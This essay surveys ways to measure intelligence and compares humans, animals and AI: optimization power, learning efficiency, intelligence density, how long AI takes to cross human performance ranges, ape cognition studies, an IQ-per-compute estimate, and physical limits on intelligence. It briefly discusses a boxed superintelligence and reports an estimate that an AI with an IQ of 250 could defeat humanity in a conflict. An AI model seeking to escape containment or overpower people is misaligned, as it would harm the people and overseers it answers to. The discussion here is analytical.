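The number of possible outcomes sets the maximum score. A superintelligence that opened the lock would also get 10 bits, even if it took a microsecond and the person took an hour. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. If the AI vaporised the coin and then built a power plant around the sun to keep checking that the coin was gone, it would still get only about 1 bit.

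Larger tasks allow much higher scores. A text of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and the space, has 27<sup>1,000</sup> possible versions, so the best one scores about 4,755 bits. IQ also converts a rank into a number, but the rank is among people, and being first among eight billion corresponds to only 33 bits.

Using the formula requires knowing what the mind wants. Given a random-looking sequence of 30 coin tosses, an observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that assuming a mind with certain goals make the events shorter to describe overall. Here it wouldn't, because describing the goal takes as many bits as describing the tosses.

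Outcomes also have to be counted, or assigned the probabilities they would have if the mind did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) recommends using these default probabilities. One reader notes that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one would count for more bits in the desert. The reader thinks finding the right default probabilities is most of the problem, because it requires already knowing what makes some goals harder than others.

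Even with perfect knowledge of both, the number of bits doesn't show how good a result is. *How to measure optimisation power* imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and argues that such an AI is nothing to fear. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst possible outcome. But then adding a catastrophe that never happens gives every real outcome almost the same value, and the optimization power falls towards zero. The post doesn't find a satisfactory solution to this problem.

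The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard the thinking was. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post compares two ways of producing ten million binary digits. In one, neighbouring digits must match, so the digits must be all ones or all zeros. In the other, the digits must form an audio file of a nice song. Only two sequences meet the first goal, so meeting it counts as 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Many more sequences are nice songs, so the second goal counts as fewer bits. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for a searcher that tries digits at random and learns only whether it has succeeded. The reader finds it easy because people see the pattern at once. Yudkowsky thinks how impressive an achievement seems to people is more complicated than optimization power.

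The formula also ignores the resources a mind uses. Given enough time, a program that tries every possibility would get the highest score on any finite problem. Measuring the whole system, including its hardware and deadline, can address this, since a search that never finishes achieves nothing. But that measure also counts advantages that have little to do with intelligence. In another reader's example, a fool who knows the password to an enormous bank account has much more optimization power than Einstein.

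Partly for such reasons, Yudkowsky doesn't equate optimization power with intelligence. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which accounts for the resources used and requires success in many fields. But if a data centre reasons as well as a ten-year-old, and a phone reasons as well as a nine-year-old on a thousandth of the power, the phone is far more efficient, yet most people would call the data centre more intelligent. Similarly, a superintelligence that used enormous amounts of computing could outperform humans at everything and still score lower per watt.

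### Intelligence as learning efficiency

Chollet's definition, which he published in 2019, is also a measure of efficiency. He distinguishes skill from intelligence and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Anyone can buy skill at a single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so his measure divides by both. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

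skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Prior knowledge and experience count only as far as they help with the task.

Suppose two learners start with prior knowledge of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If the first needs experience of 0.2, its value is 0.45/0.3, or 1.5. If the second needs 0.8, its value is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. The first learner is three times as intelligent on this task, though both perform it equally well.

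By Chollet's measure, intelligence is the rate at which a system turns experience into skill. A system with a low rate can still become more skilled than one with a high rate if it has much more data. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself, many more than any professional plays in a lifetime, so a professional who loses every game to it could still be the more intelligent player. A machine that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns performance, could also score below a human on Chollet's measure if it had learned inefficiently. The formula has no fixed maximum, but Chollet argues that any learner can extract only so much from its experience and that humans are close to this limit.

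Generalisation difficulty is where the mathematics runs into the same trouble as universal intelligence. It is the share of the final solution that the best solution to the training examples doesn't already contain:

length of the final solution, given the training solution / length of the final solution

Both lengths are Kolmogorov complexities. A difficulty near 0 means that the training examples reveal nearly everything, and a difficulty of 1 means that they don't help at all. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that the choice of programming language can move the same task from near 0 to almost 1. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every program, the lengths are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and the difficulty is almost 1. Researchers could agree on a language with as little built-in knowledge as possible,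 but even then no program could calculate the lengths in general, or even estimate them all to within a fixed error.

Gurevich nevertheless likes the idea of learning efficiency and thinks it doesn't depend on the formula. Chollet also made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which was the original version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. In each puzzle, the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as the idea that the world consists of separate objects. Everyone gets the same few examples, which limits the experience available on each puzzle. But the score is the share of puzzles solved, so it doesn't measure prior knowledge or earlier practice on similar puzzles.

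### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a ratio that requires no rewards, preferences or training history:

intelligence density = log<sub>2</sub>(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits

Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict another. An XOR gate, a circuit that reports whether two binary inputs differ, has two outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is log<sub>2</sub>2/4, or 0.25. A multiplication table for single digits has 81 entries of about 7 bits each, or 567 bits, and a density of 0.011. Adding 100 bits of rules for carrying digits lets the same table multiply numbers of any length. Its density is then about 1 for 100-digit numbers and increases without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that such a system "knows" multiplication, whereas a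 larger table merely memorises more answers.

Choi's counting is inconsistent. Choi counts the gate's two different outputs rather than its four possible inputs, but counts all 81 entries of the table even though it contains only 36 different products. Counting the gate the same way as the table would give it a density of 0.5.

The lack of a maximum is of limited use for comparing minds. In any fixed domain, a larger system has a lower density unless its outputs multiply too. Choi puts the brain's description at about 10<sup>14</sup> bits, and says that a single gate is denser than a brain. Comparing growth in density doesn't help either, because the densities of a human brain, a large language model and the multiplication rules all increase without limit as their domains expand. Choi puts all three in the same category, and a superintelligence would belong there too. The definition also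 ignores whether the outputs are correct. Nobody has calculated the density of a brain or a language model, because that would require working out which of their outputs are independent.

### Which measures could compare people with machines

| Measure | Maximum | Can anyone calculate it? | Used on both people and machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Below 1, reached by AIXI | No | Only in simplified tests |
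| AIQ | Limited by the range of rewards | Yes, by sampling | Legg and Veness tested only machines |
| Optimization power | log<sub>2</sub> of the number of outcomes | Only for outcomes that one can rank and count | No standard test exists |
| Learning efficiency | None in the formula | No | Not the formula, but people and machines take ARC |
| Intelligence density | None | For very simple systems | No |

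The broadest definitions of intelligence are the hardest to calculate. Legg and Hutter defend such definitions by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no pattern that any program could exploit. No finite set of tests can establish this, but if mathematicians defined randomness by a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would therefore keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests of it.

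That is a reasonable defence of a definition, but measuring the gap requires a test. ARC scores, like other benchmark scores, cannot exceed 100 per cent. Universal psychometrics could avoid this limit by making tasks harder until the machine fails, as long as testers can still check the solutions.

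## How far apart minds are

Abstract definitions of intelligence are hard to turn into tests, so most arguments about the size of the gap between humans and a superintelligence start from familiar minds: mice, chimpanzees, ordinary people and Einstein.

### From mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky compares two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The first runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how the scale looks in everyday life. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other a little further along, and continues far to the right. Yudkowsky argues that the two people belong close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ much less from each other than either differs from a chimpanzee's. When he showed the second drawing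 at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Scott Alexander spelled out the forecast implied by the second drawing in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. An AI that reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030 might reach an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

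But similar brains can perform very differently. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, calls the argument from near-identical brains only "superficially plausible". AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that people should vary a lot, however hard it is to improve on the best brains, because harmful mutations arise in every generation and breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse. A brain-dead person's brain often has nearly the same design as a healthy one, but this doesn't make it easy to improve an AI from the level of a dead human to that of a living one.

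Measurements of performance don't settle how wide the human range is either. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, one participant cites a 1935 finding by the psychologist David Wechsler that the best and worst of a thousand people often differ by a factor of only two or three on abilities with natural units, including running speed. AI Impacts cites much larger differences in output. For example, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. But output also depends on training and persistence, so a tenfold difference in output needn't mean a tenfold difference in ability.

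The same discussion mentions an experiment from the 1960s in which animals and people had to learn to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the fastest human group 138. By subtraction, the human range of 622 trials is slightly smaller than the 710 trials between monkeys and children. By division it is much larger, because the fastest people learned 5.5 times as quickly as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as quickly as the monkeys. (Part of that human range is a difference in age.)

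Alexander runs into the same ambiguity with the encephalisation quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if you subtract the scores (5 versus 2), but smaller if you divide them (3 versus 5).

### How long machines take to cross the human range

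One way to measure the gap between two levels of human ability is by how long machines take to get from one to the other. This avoids having to choose between subtracting and dividing scores, because the dates on which a machine passes each level are the same on every scale. Yudkowsky's drawing shows human minds as a tiny distance apart, and Alexander found it convincing until he saw Grace's data on chess and Go. Machines needed decades to get from weak human play to the best in those games, and he wondered why they took so long if the distance was so small.

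AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a contest in which programs get five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five untrained people got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. A person who had practised on several hundred images got about 95 per cent. The program AlexNet reached 84.7 per cent in 2012, and another program passed 95 per cent in 2015.

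AI took much longer to go from beating beginners to beating a strong professional at the video game StarCraft. Programmers could probably write a bot that beat beginners when the game came out in 1998, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, though this didn't show that it was better than every professional.

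AI has moved through the human range faster on some newer tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a system built on GPT-4 scored 39 per cent in late 2023, against 34 per cent for skilled people from other fields who could search the web. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored about 78 per cent on a selected subset of the questions, on which experts scored about 70. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives AI models IQ questions that it keeps off the internet. The best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026.

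| Task | Lower human level | Higher human level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | Untrained people, 2012 | Practised annotator, 2015 | 3 years |
| StarCraft | Beginners, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Specialists, 2016 | 20 years |
| Quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champions | Best champions, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |
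| Graduate science questions | Skilled non-experts, 2023 | Experts, 2024 | About 1 year |
| Offline IQ questions | 25th percentile, 2024 | 95th percentile, 2026 | About 2 years |

These intervals don't cover equal parts of the human range. The *Jeopardy!* figure starts at champion level, and AI Impacts guesses that the full crossing would have taken at least ten years. The programs for eye disease started just below expert level, so their 20 years cover only the top of the range. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson describes this period as "around ten years", which doesn't match the dates on the page. The practised annotator is a weak stand-in for the best possible human, since few people train seriously to label photographs. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that researchers test some programs only against experts, which makes the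 start of a crossing impossible to date.

Alexander considers several explanations for AI's slow progress through the range of human ability. He thinks Grace's point about mutations explains why people differ, but not why the distance from an average person to Einstein would be comparable to the distance from a mouse to an average person.

Another possibility is that people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does only a few operations per second no matter how fast the computer is. Weak chess players might be using their brains in a similarly indirect way, while strong players have found a more direct one. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving relies on vision and coordination,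 for which our brains are well suited, yet in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

Alternatively, machines may be far above us at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that their average falls within the human range. Alexander accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average falls there so often. One of his readers has a good answer, that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance. For example, nobody measured how long calculators took to cross the human range in arithmetic.

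Alexander's last explanation is that Hofstadter was right. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A steadily improving AI would then spend most of its time inside the human range. This would be less reassuring than it sounds, because evolution would have increased intelligence enormously in the few million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That suggests intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

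Crossing times also depend on effort and method. Another reader notes that old chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. The number of sequences grows exponentially with depth, so exponentially faster computers increased the depth only at a steady rate. A slow crossing can therefore show that the method was inefficient, and a new method or a larger budget can shorten the next crossing.

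### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

People who expect a vast gap often say that a superintelligence will be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. *How Smart Are Humans?* describes the usual argument, which is that humans are much smarter than animals, so the range of possible minds must be wide, and it would be surprising if we happened to be at the top. Using the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a yardstick requires knowing what that gap consists of.

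*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries or care centres. Each child and ape did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as an experimenter moved it between cups, and six were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

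| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Following a reward whose cup moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to the right cup | 72% | 74% | 73% |

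The chimpanzees also did better than the children at adding quantities, by 69 per cent to 64. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans don't simply have more general intelligence than apes, since the children would then have led in both areas. They argue that toddlers have a special talent for learning from other people, which lets them learn language, mathematics and the rest of their culture as they grow up. Because the children also led on most of the tasks about causes, the researchers mention a rival explanation, that children are better at grasping hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

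One weakness of the comparison is that the children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) criticises how researchers compare apes and children. The University of Portsmouth's *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition* summarises the objection that apes from institutions will naturally do worse than children from Western families at Western practices such as pointing. In this experiment, though, the apes did as well as the children at pointing and far worse at learning from a demonstration. Tomasello and Call had told an earlier critic, in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones.

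The test barely separates some very different animals, which is a more serious problem for the yardstick. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons performed largely like apes. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave the tasks to three species of lemur and excluded from the comparison the two tasks that almost no lemur solved. The lemurs did worse than apes and monkeys on physical tasks but about equally well on social ones. A mouse lemur's brain is 1.6 cubic centimetres, less than 1/200 the volume of a chimpanzee's.

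If Herrmann and colleagues are right, much of the gap between a chimpanzee and an adult physicist comes from thousands of years of accumulated culture, which a modest difference in individual ability made possible. The chimpanzee-human gap is therefore a bad unit for measuring the gap between humans and a superintelligence. There may be no second threshold of this kind, since people can already share and build on what they know. But AI systems that copy their skills to each other instantly might gain as much over us as we gained over apes. The experiment doesn't establish which is true, but it shows that a huge gap in achievement doesn't require an equally huge gap in every skill.

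### How many IQ points a factor of ten in computing buys

According to a 2026 estimate, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 50 IQ points. The figure comes from comparing the widths of two sets of logistic curves.

The first set describes AI. As effective compute grows, scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10 to 90 per cent within half an order of magnitude to two, or about one on average. The second set describes people. On a typical IQ question, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of 25 to 70 or more IQ points, with an average of about 50. If both widths represent the same increase in ability, then

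1 order of magnitude of effective compute ≈ 50 IQ points

IQ scores express only ranks, but between about 70 and 145 they agree closely with ability estimates from item response models. Anything above 145 is extrapolation.

An IQ of 1,000 is 900 points above the average person's, so at 50 points per order of magnitude, reaching it would take 18 orders of magnitude. The estimate's author considers anything from 25 to 100 points plausible, which gives a range of 9 to 36. At the recent pace of one order of magnitude a year, 18 would take about 18 years, but the author doubts that this is physically possible. Conventional chips can improve by about five orders of magnitude before they reach the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Better algorithms might add another five, though that is a guess. The remaining eight would have to come from more hardware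 and power. Data centres already use around one per cent of the world's electricity, so growth beyond a factor of about a hundred would need a much larger economy.

The author also considers using the sun's entire output, which might provide 25 orders of magnitude more computing than today's chips, worth about 1,250 points. With some allowance for algorithms, the limit for our solar system would be somewhere near 2,000. At 25 points per order of magnitude, the same computing would be worth 625 points, and at 100 it would be worth 2,500.

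Commenters raised two good objections. One is that test designers choose the widths. They release tests that current models fail, and they mix easy and hard questions to make the tests last, so the curves might look the same however fast AI improved. The author replies that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which makes that the natural scale. This is a reasonable argument for using the logarithm, but it doesn't answer the objection that designers choose the width, which determines the 50 points. If designers had used a narrower range of difficulty and a typical test spanned half an order of magnitude of compute, the same method would give 100 points.

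The commenter also objects that the small and large versions of current models don't seem to differ as much as they should. If halving a model's size corresponds to a quarter of the training compute, the smaller model should lose about 30 IQ points. The author answers that companies train small models to imitate large ones, which makes them unusually good for their size.

The widths may also measure different things in people and machines. How gradually success rises with ability depends partly on lapses and lucky guesses, as Michell argued about the Rasch model, and there is no reason to expect people and AI models to be equally erratic. The most direct evidence suggests a gain of less than 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute. TrackingAI's scores rose by 15 to 20 points a year while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. At that rate, reaching an IQ of 1,000 would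 take 45 to 60 orders of magnitude more compute. The author treats 15 to 20 as a lower bound because AI models do very well on some questions and badly on others, which slows the rise of their total score. That may be right, but the figure of 50 is then a rough guess that nobody has tested.

Even if 1,000 is out of reach, a much smaller gap could be decisive. On a question whose 10-to-90 range is 50 points wide, a lead of 50 points multiplies the odds of success by 81. If two minds are 100 points apart and such a question is exactly halfway between them, the stronger mind has a 98.8 per cent chance of solving it and the weaker one 1.2 per cent. The estimate's author concludes that an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably defeat us in a conflict if it could choose the problems that decided the outcome.

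### Exchange rates between minds

An exchange rate is a more practical measure of such a lead than IQ points, which don't measure what it would take to make up for it. The exchange rate is how much time, or how many people, it would take to match what the stronger mind achieves on a given task. Time and number of people both have a true zero, so "a thousand times" has a definite meaning.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and the gap with humans is measured differently for each. A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. If it runs a thousand times as fast, one person would need a thousand days to match a day of its thinking. A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group, including today's companies and scientific community. The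 natural measure of the gap is the number of people needed to match it. A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. It may be able to do tasks that no number of people could, just as no number of chimpanzees could prove a theorem.

Exchange rates can rise very steeply with ability. Suppose that many people attempt a problem independently, that anyone can recognise a correct answer, and that one success is enough. If each person succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* people succeeds is

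1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

For small *p*, this reaches one half when *N* is about 0.69/*p*. The table applies the formula to a problem the stronger mind solves half the time, using the 50-point width from the IQ estimate.

| Lead of the stronger mind | One person's chance | People needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 IQ points | 1 in 82 | 57 |
| 100 | 1 in 6,562 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 1 in 43 million | 30 million |
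| 300 | 1 in 280 billion | 200 billion |

Each additional IQ point multiplies the number of people needed to match the smarter mind, so a modest gap in points can correspond to an enormous number of people. The figures for large leads shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody knows whether the logistic curve holds for such small chances of success. Because people share blind spots, extra attempts help less than the formula assumes, but people can also divide up a problem, which makes adding people more useful.

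Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the World" is the best-known attempt to match many weaker players against one stronger player. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part online. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World voted on its moves after reading suggestions from four young experts. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

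Kasparov's win over 50,000 people reflects how the group combined its members' ideas as much as how many members it had. A vote picks the move that looks best to most voters, and weaker players often can't recognise the best move when someone proposes it. On a problem with an easily checked answer, such as finding the factors of a large number, one good idea among 50,000 would have been enough. The World team also played far better than its typical member could have alone, largely because a few strong players coordinated the analysis. A single game therefore can't establish how many weaker players equal one stronger player.

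A harder test is to ask how many average physicists it would have taken to produce general relativity, and how long they would have needed. Einstein had the first key idea in 1907, that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and presented the final equations in November 1915. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one participant gives the theory as an example of something the median person could never have invented. Another objects that this is circular, because someone has to be the best, so the hardest human achievements will be out of reach for the median person however narrow the human range is.

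The history gives only partial answers. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann supplied much of the geometry, and *Einstein's Superpowers* stresses how much Einstein could draw on earlier ideas such as Mach's principle. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and submitted closely related equations that November, so one outstanding mathematician nearly matched Einstein on the last step in a few months. We don't know the rate for the first steps, because other physicists worked on gravity in those years without finding the same path, and we can't tell what they would have done with another fifty years.

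To help readers picture a superintelligence, Yudkowsky compares it to a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins. In a story he discusses in *My Childhood Role Model*, this civilisation thinks for decades about a small amount of data. He chose this comparison because people who imagine a boxed superintelligence looking through a webcam assume it wouldn't understand what it saw, and don't ask what they could work out themselves with enough time. The story makes a large gap easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that one machine could match that many Einsteins.

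### Whether humans can understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a quality superintelligence is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. The idea resembles universality in computing, where any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create new explanations, and that there is no higher one. If he is right, an AI could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to add to our own.

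If Deutsch is right, every exchange rate in time is finite, at least for a person with unlimited notes. Chimpanzees would differ from people in this respect, since they presumably couldn't learn quantum mechanics even in a billion years. But universality doesn't determine how long a computation takes. The girl's Minecraft calculator is universal enough to do her homework, but it is extremely slow. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second does more in one second than a person working by hand at one operation a second could in 30 million years. A person who followed a superintelligence's program step by step at that rate would eventually produce its answers, but long after they mattered and perhaps without understanding them.

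Understanding an explanation also takes much less work than finding it. Students now learn general relativity in about a year, although Einstein took eight years to create it. People might be able to follow every idea a superintelligence explained to them and still be unable to find those ideas themselves in any useful amount of time. Deutsch's thesis therefore limits the kind of gap that can exist but not its size.

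### Strange intelligence

Each exchange rate applies to one task, and a system's rates can differ greatly between tasks. For today's AI models, the rate would be above a thousand for reading speed and below one for folding laundry. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no principled way to combine such differences into a single ranking. That would require listing all kinds of tasks, giving each a weight and adding up the scores, and someone else could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different result.

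They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Such mistakes don't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that an AI has the broad abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people. They also expect AI to skip the stage of being humanlike overall. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they think that systems with great strengths and some lasting weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at almost everything.

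This undermines any claim that an AI is a definite number of times as intelligent as a person, including the IQ estimate. It doesn't rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a mind that does better at every task ranks higher under any set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that AI will keep some weaknesses because its architecture differs from ours, but that difference doesn't guarantee that its weakest abilities will stay below the human level. Even if a few did, they wouldn't necessarily protect us. Chimpanzees are better than toddlers at getting food with a stick, but people still decide what happens to chimpanzees.

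## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

Comparing existing minds doesn't tell us how much better a mind could be. People who doubt that AI can go far beyond us often argue in three steps:

1. Every physical process has limits.
2. Thinking is a physical process, so intelligence has a ceiling.
3. The ceiling is close to the human level.

The first two steps are plausible. As far as physicists know, a region of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so only finitely many different machines could fit inside it. However we rank them, at least one will have none ranked above it. But the third step doesn't follow, because the limit could be far above the human level, just as the speed of light, which limits how fast anyone can run, is about 25 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinters.

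### Kelly's five heresies

Kelly moves from the second step to the third in a few sentences. He notes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, infers that reason must be finite too, and asks why its limit couldn't be at or just above our level. But most of the limits in his examples are extremely far from the human scale, which suggests that the limit of reason may be too.

There are also biological reasons to doubt that humans are at the maximum. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that we are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since we started one as soon as we were able to. A commenter in *why do people think intelligence will be easy* lists constraints on the brain that a computer doesn't share, such as the size of the birth canal, calorie supply and trade-offs with other organs. These arguments make it unlikely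 that the human brain is the best possible mind, but they don't show how much more intelligent a mind without these constraints would be.

Kelly's article lists five "heresies", the fourth of which is that intelligence is finite. The first, that intelligence has no single dimension, makes it unclear what being near the maximum would mean. Kelly gives each dimension its own limit and expects machines to exceed us on many of them. His second heresy is that neither humans nor AIs have general-purpose minds, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. The third is that cost will prevent machines from thinking as humans do, since only brain-like tissue could run the same processes at the same speed. But a superintelligence wouldn't have to think like a human or be the best possible at anything. It could make bad trade-offs and still outperform us if it had far more resources. The fifth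 heresy, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, concerns how useful more intelligence would be.

### Energy and heat

The Landauer limit for erasing one bit is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which would be enough to erase 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

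The brain has around 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on about one signal per second. Even if each signal were equivalent to erasing 1,000 bits of information, the brain would compute about 70,000 times less than the physical limit for its power supply. Machines can also use more power than a brain, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much. Multiplying the two factors leaves room for more than 10<sup>11</sup> times the brain's computation. This estimate is crude, but it would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for the physical limit to be near the human level.

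Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, expects hardware to become a constraint much sooner because Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing. But this slowdown limits how quickly a single chip improves, and a company can connect as many chips as it can afford to buy and power.

Physics allows far more computation than a brain performs, but the ceiling on intelligence could still be near the human level if additional computation achieved very little. There are two main arguments that it would achieve very little.

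### Hard problems and good approximations

If solving a problem means trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no decisions, it takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. A machine with 10<sup>11</sup> times our computing power could then handle only 37 more decisions than we can.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that a combinatorial explosion of this kind might put humans near the point where more intelligence stops helping much. It observes that computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication and by a smaller one at chess, and couldn't yet match a competent person at writing novels or software. The machines' advantage shrank as tasks became more open-ended, but the essay leaves open whether this pattern reflects a law or just the state of AI at the time. Its claim that a computer playing without its queen couldn't beat the human champion has held up poorly,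 since Leela has beaten a grandmaster at that handicap, at least in one-minute games.

The venture capitalist Martin Casado, quoted in Shapira's *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, makes the stronger claim that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe". Shapira takes this to mean that a superhuman engineer is impossible because simulating even parts of the world is too hard. Shapira replies that intelligence is the ability to hit small, valuable targets in enormous search spaces. Engineers already do this without a full simulation. For example, they can design a bridge that stands up without modeling every atom in it.

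The mathematics of hard problems supports Shapira. One well-known hard problem is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 60 cities there are about as many possible trips as there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and others have found a route through 1.9 million places on Earth that is provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. Proofs of hardness concern exact answers in the worst case. Real problems often have exploitable structure, and a nearly perfect answer is usually good enough.

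But people can also find good approximations. When they draw a route by eye through a few dozen points, it is usually within several per cent of the shortest one, so a superintelligence could beat them only slightly. With 85,900 points they would do much worse. How close people are to the ceiling on the same task can therefore depend on the size of the problem.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error *ε* doubles every *τ* days, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches *L*, the forecast is useful for

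*T* = *τ* log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/*ε*) days

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each further refinement adds less time than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that these gains add up to a finite limit, which meteorologists now commonly put at about two weeks.

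Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns are useful for about ten days, so Hartmann is too pessimistic in arguing that nobody, not even an AI 1,000 times smarter, could predict the weather more than three days ahead. A five-day forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980. AI models trained on decades of past weather often beat the older physics-based programs, but they extend the useful range by hours or perhaps a day. Forecasters may therefore have covered about two-thirds of the possible range, and further progress will be slow. But they needed satellites and supercomputers to get this far. A person with a barometer can forecast only a day or two ahead, so the ceiling on weather forecasting is well above the unaided human level.

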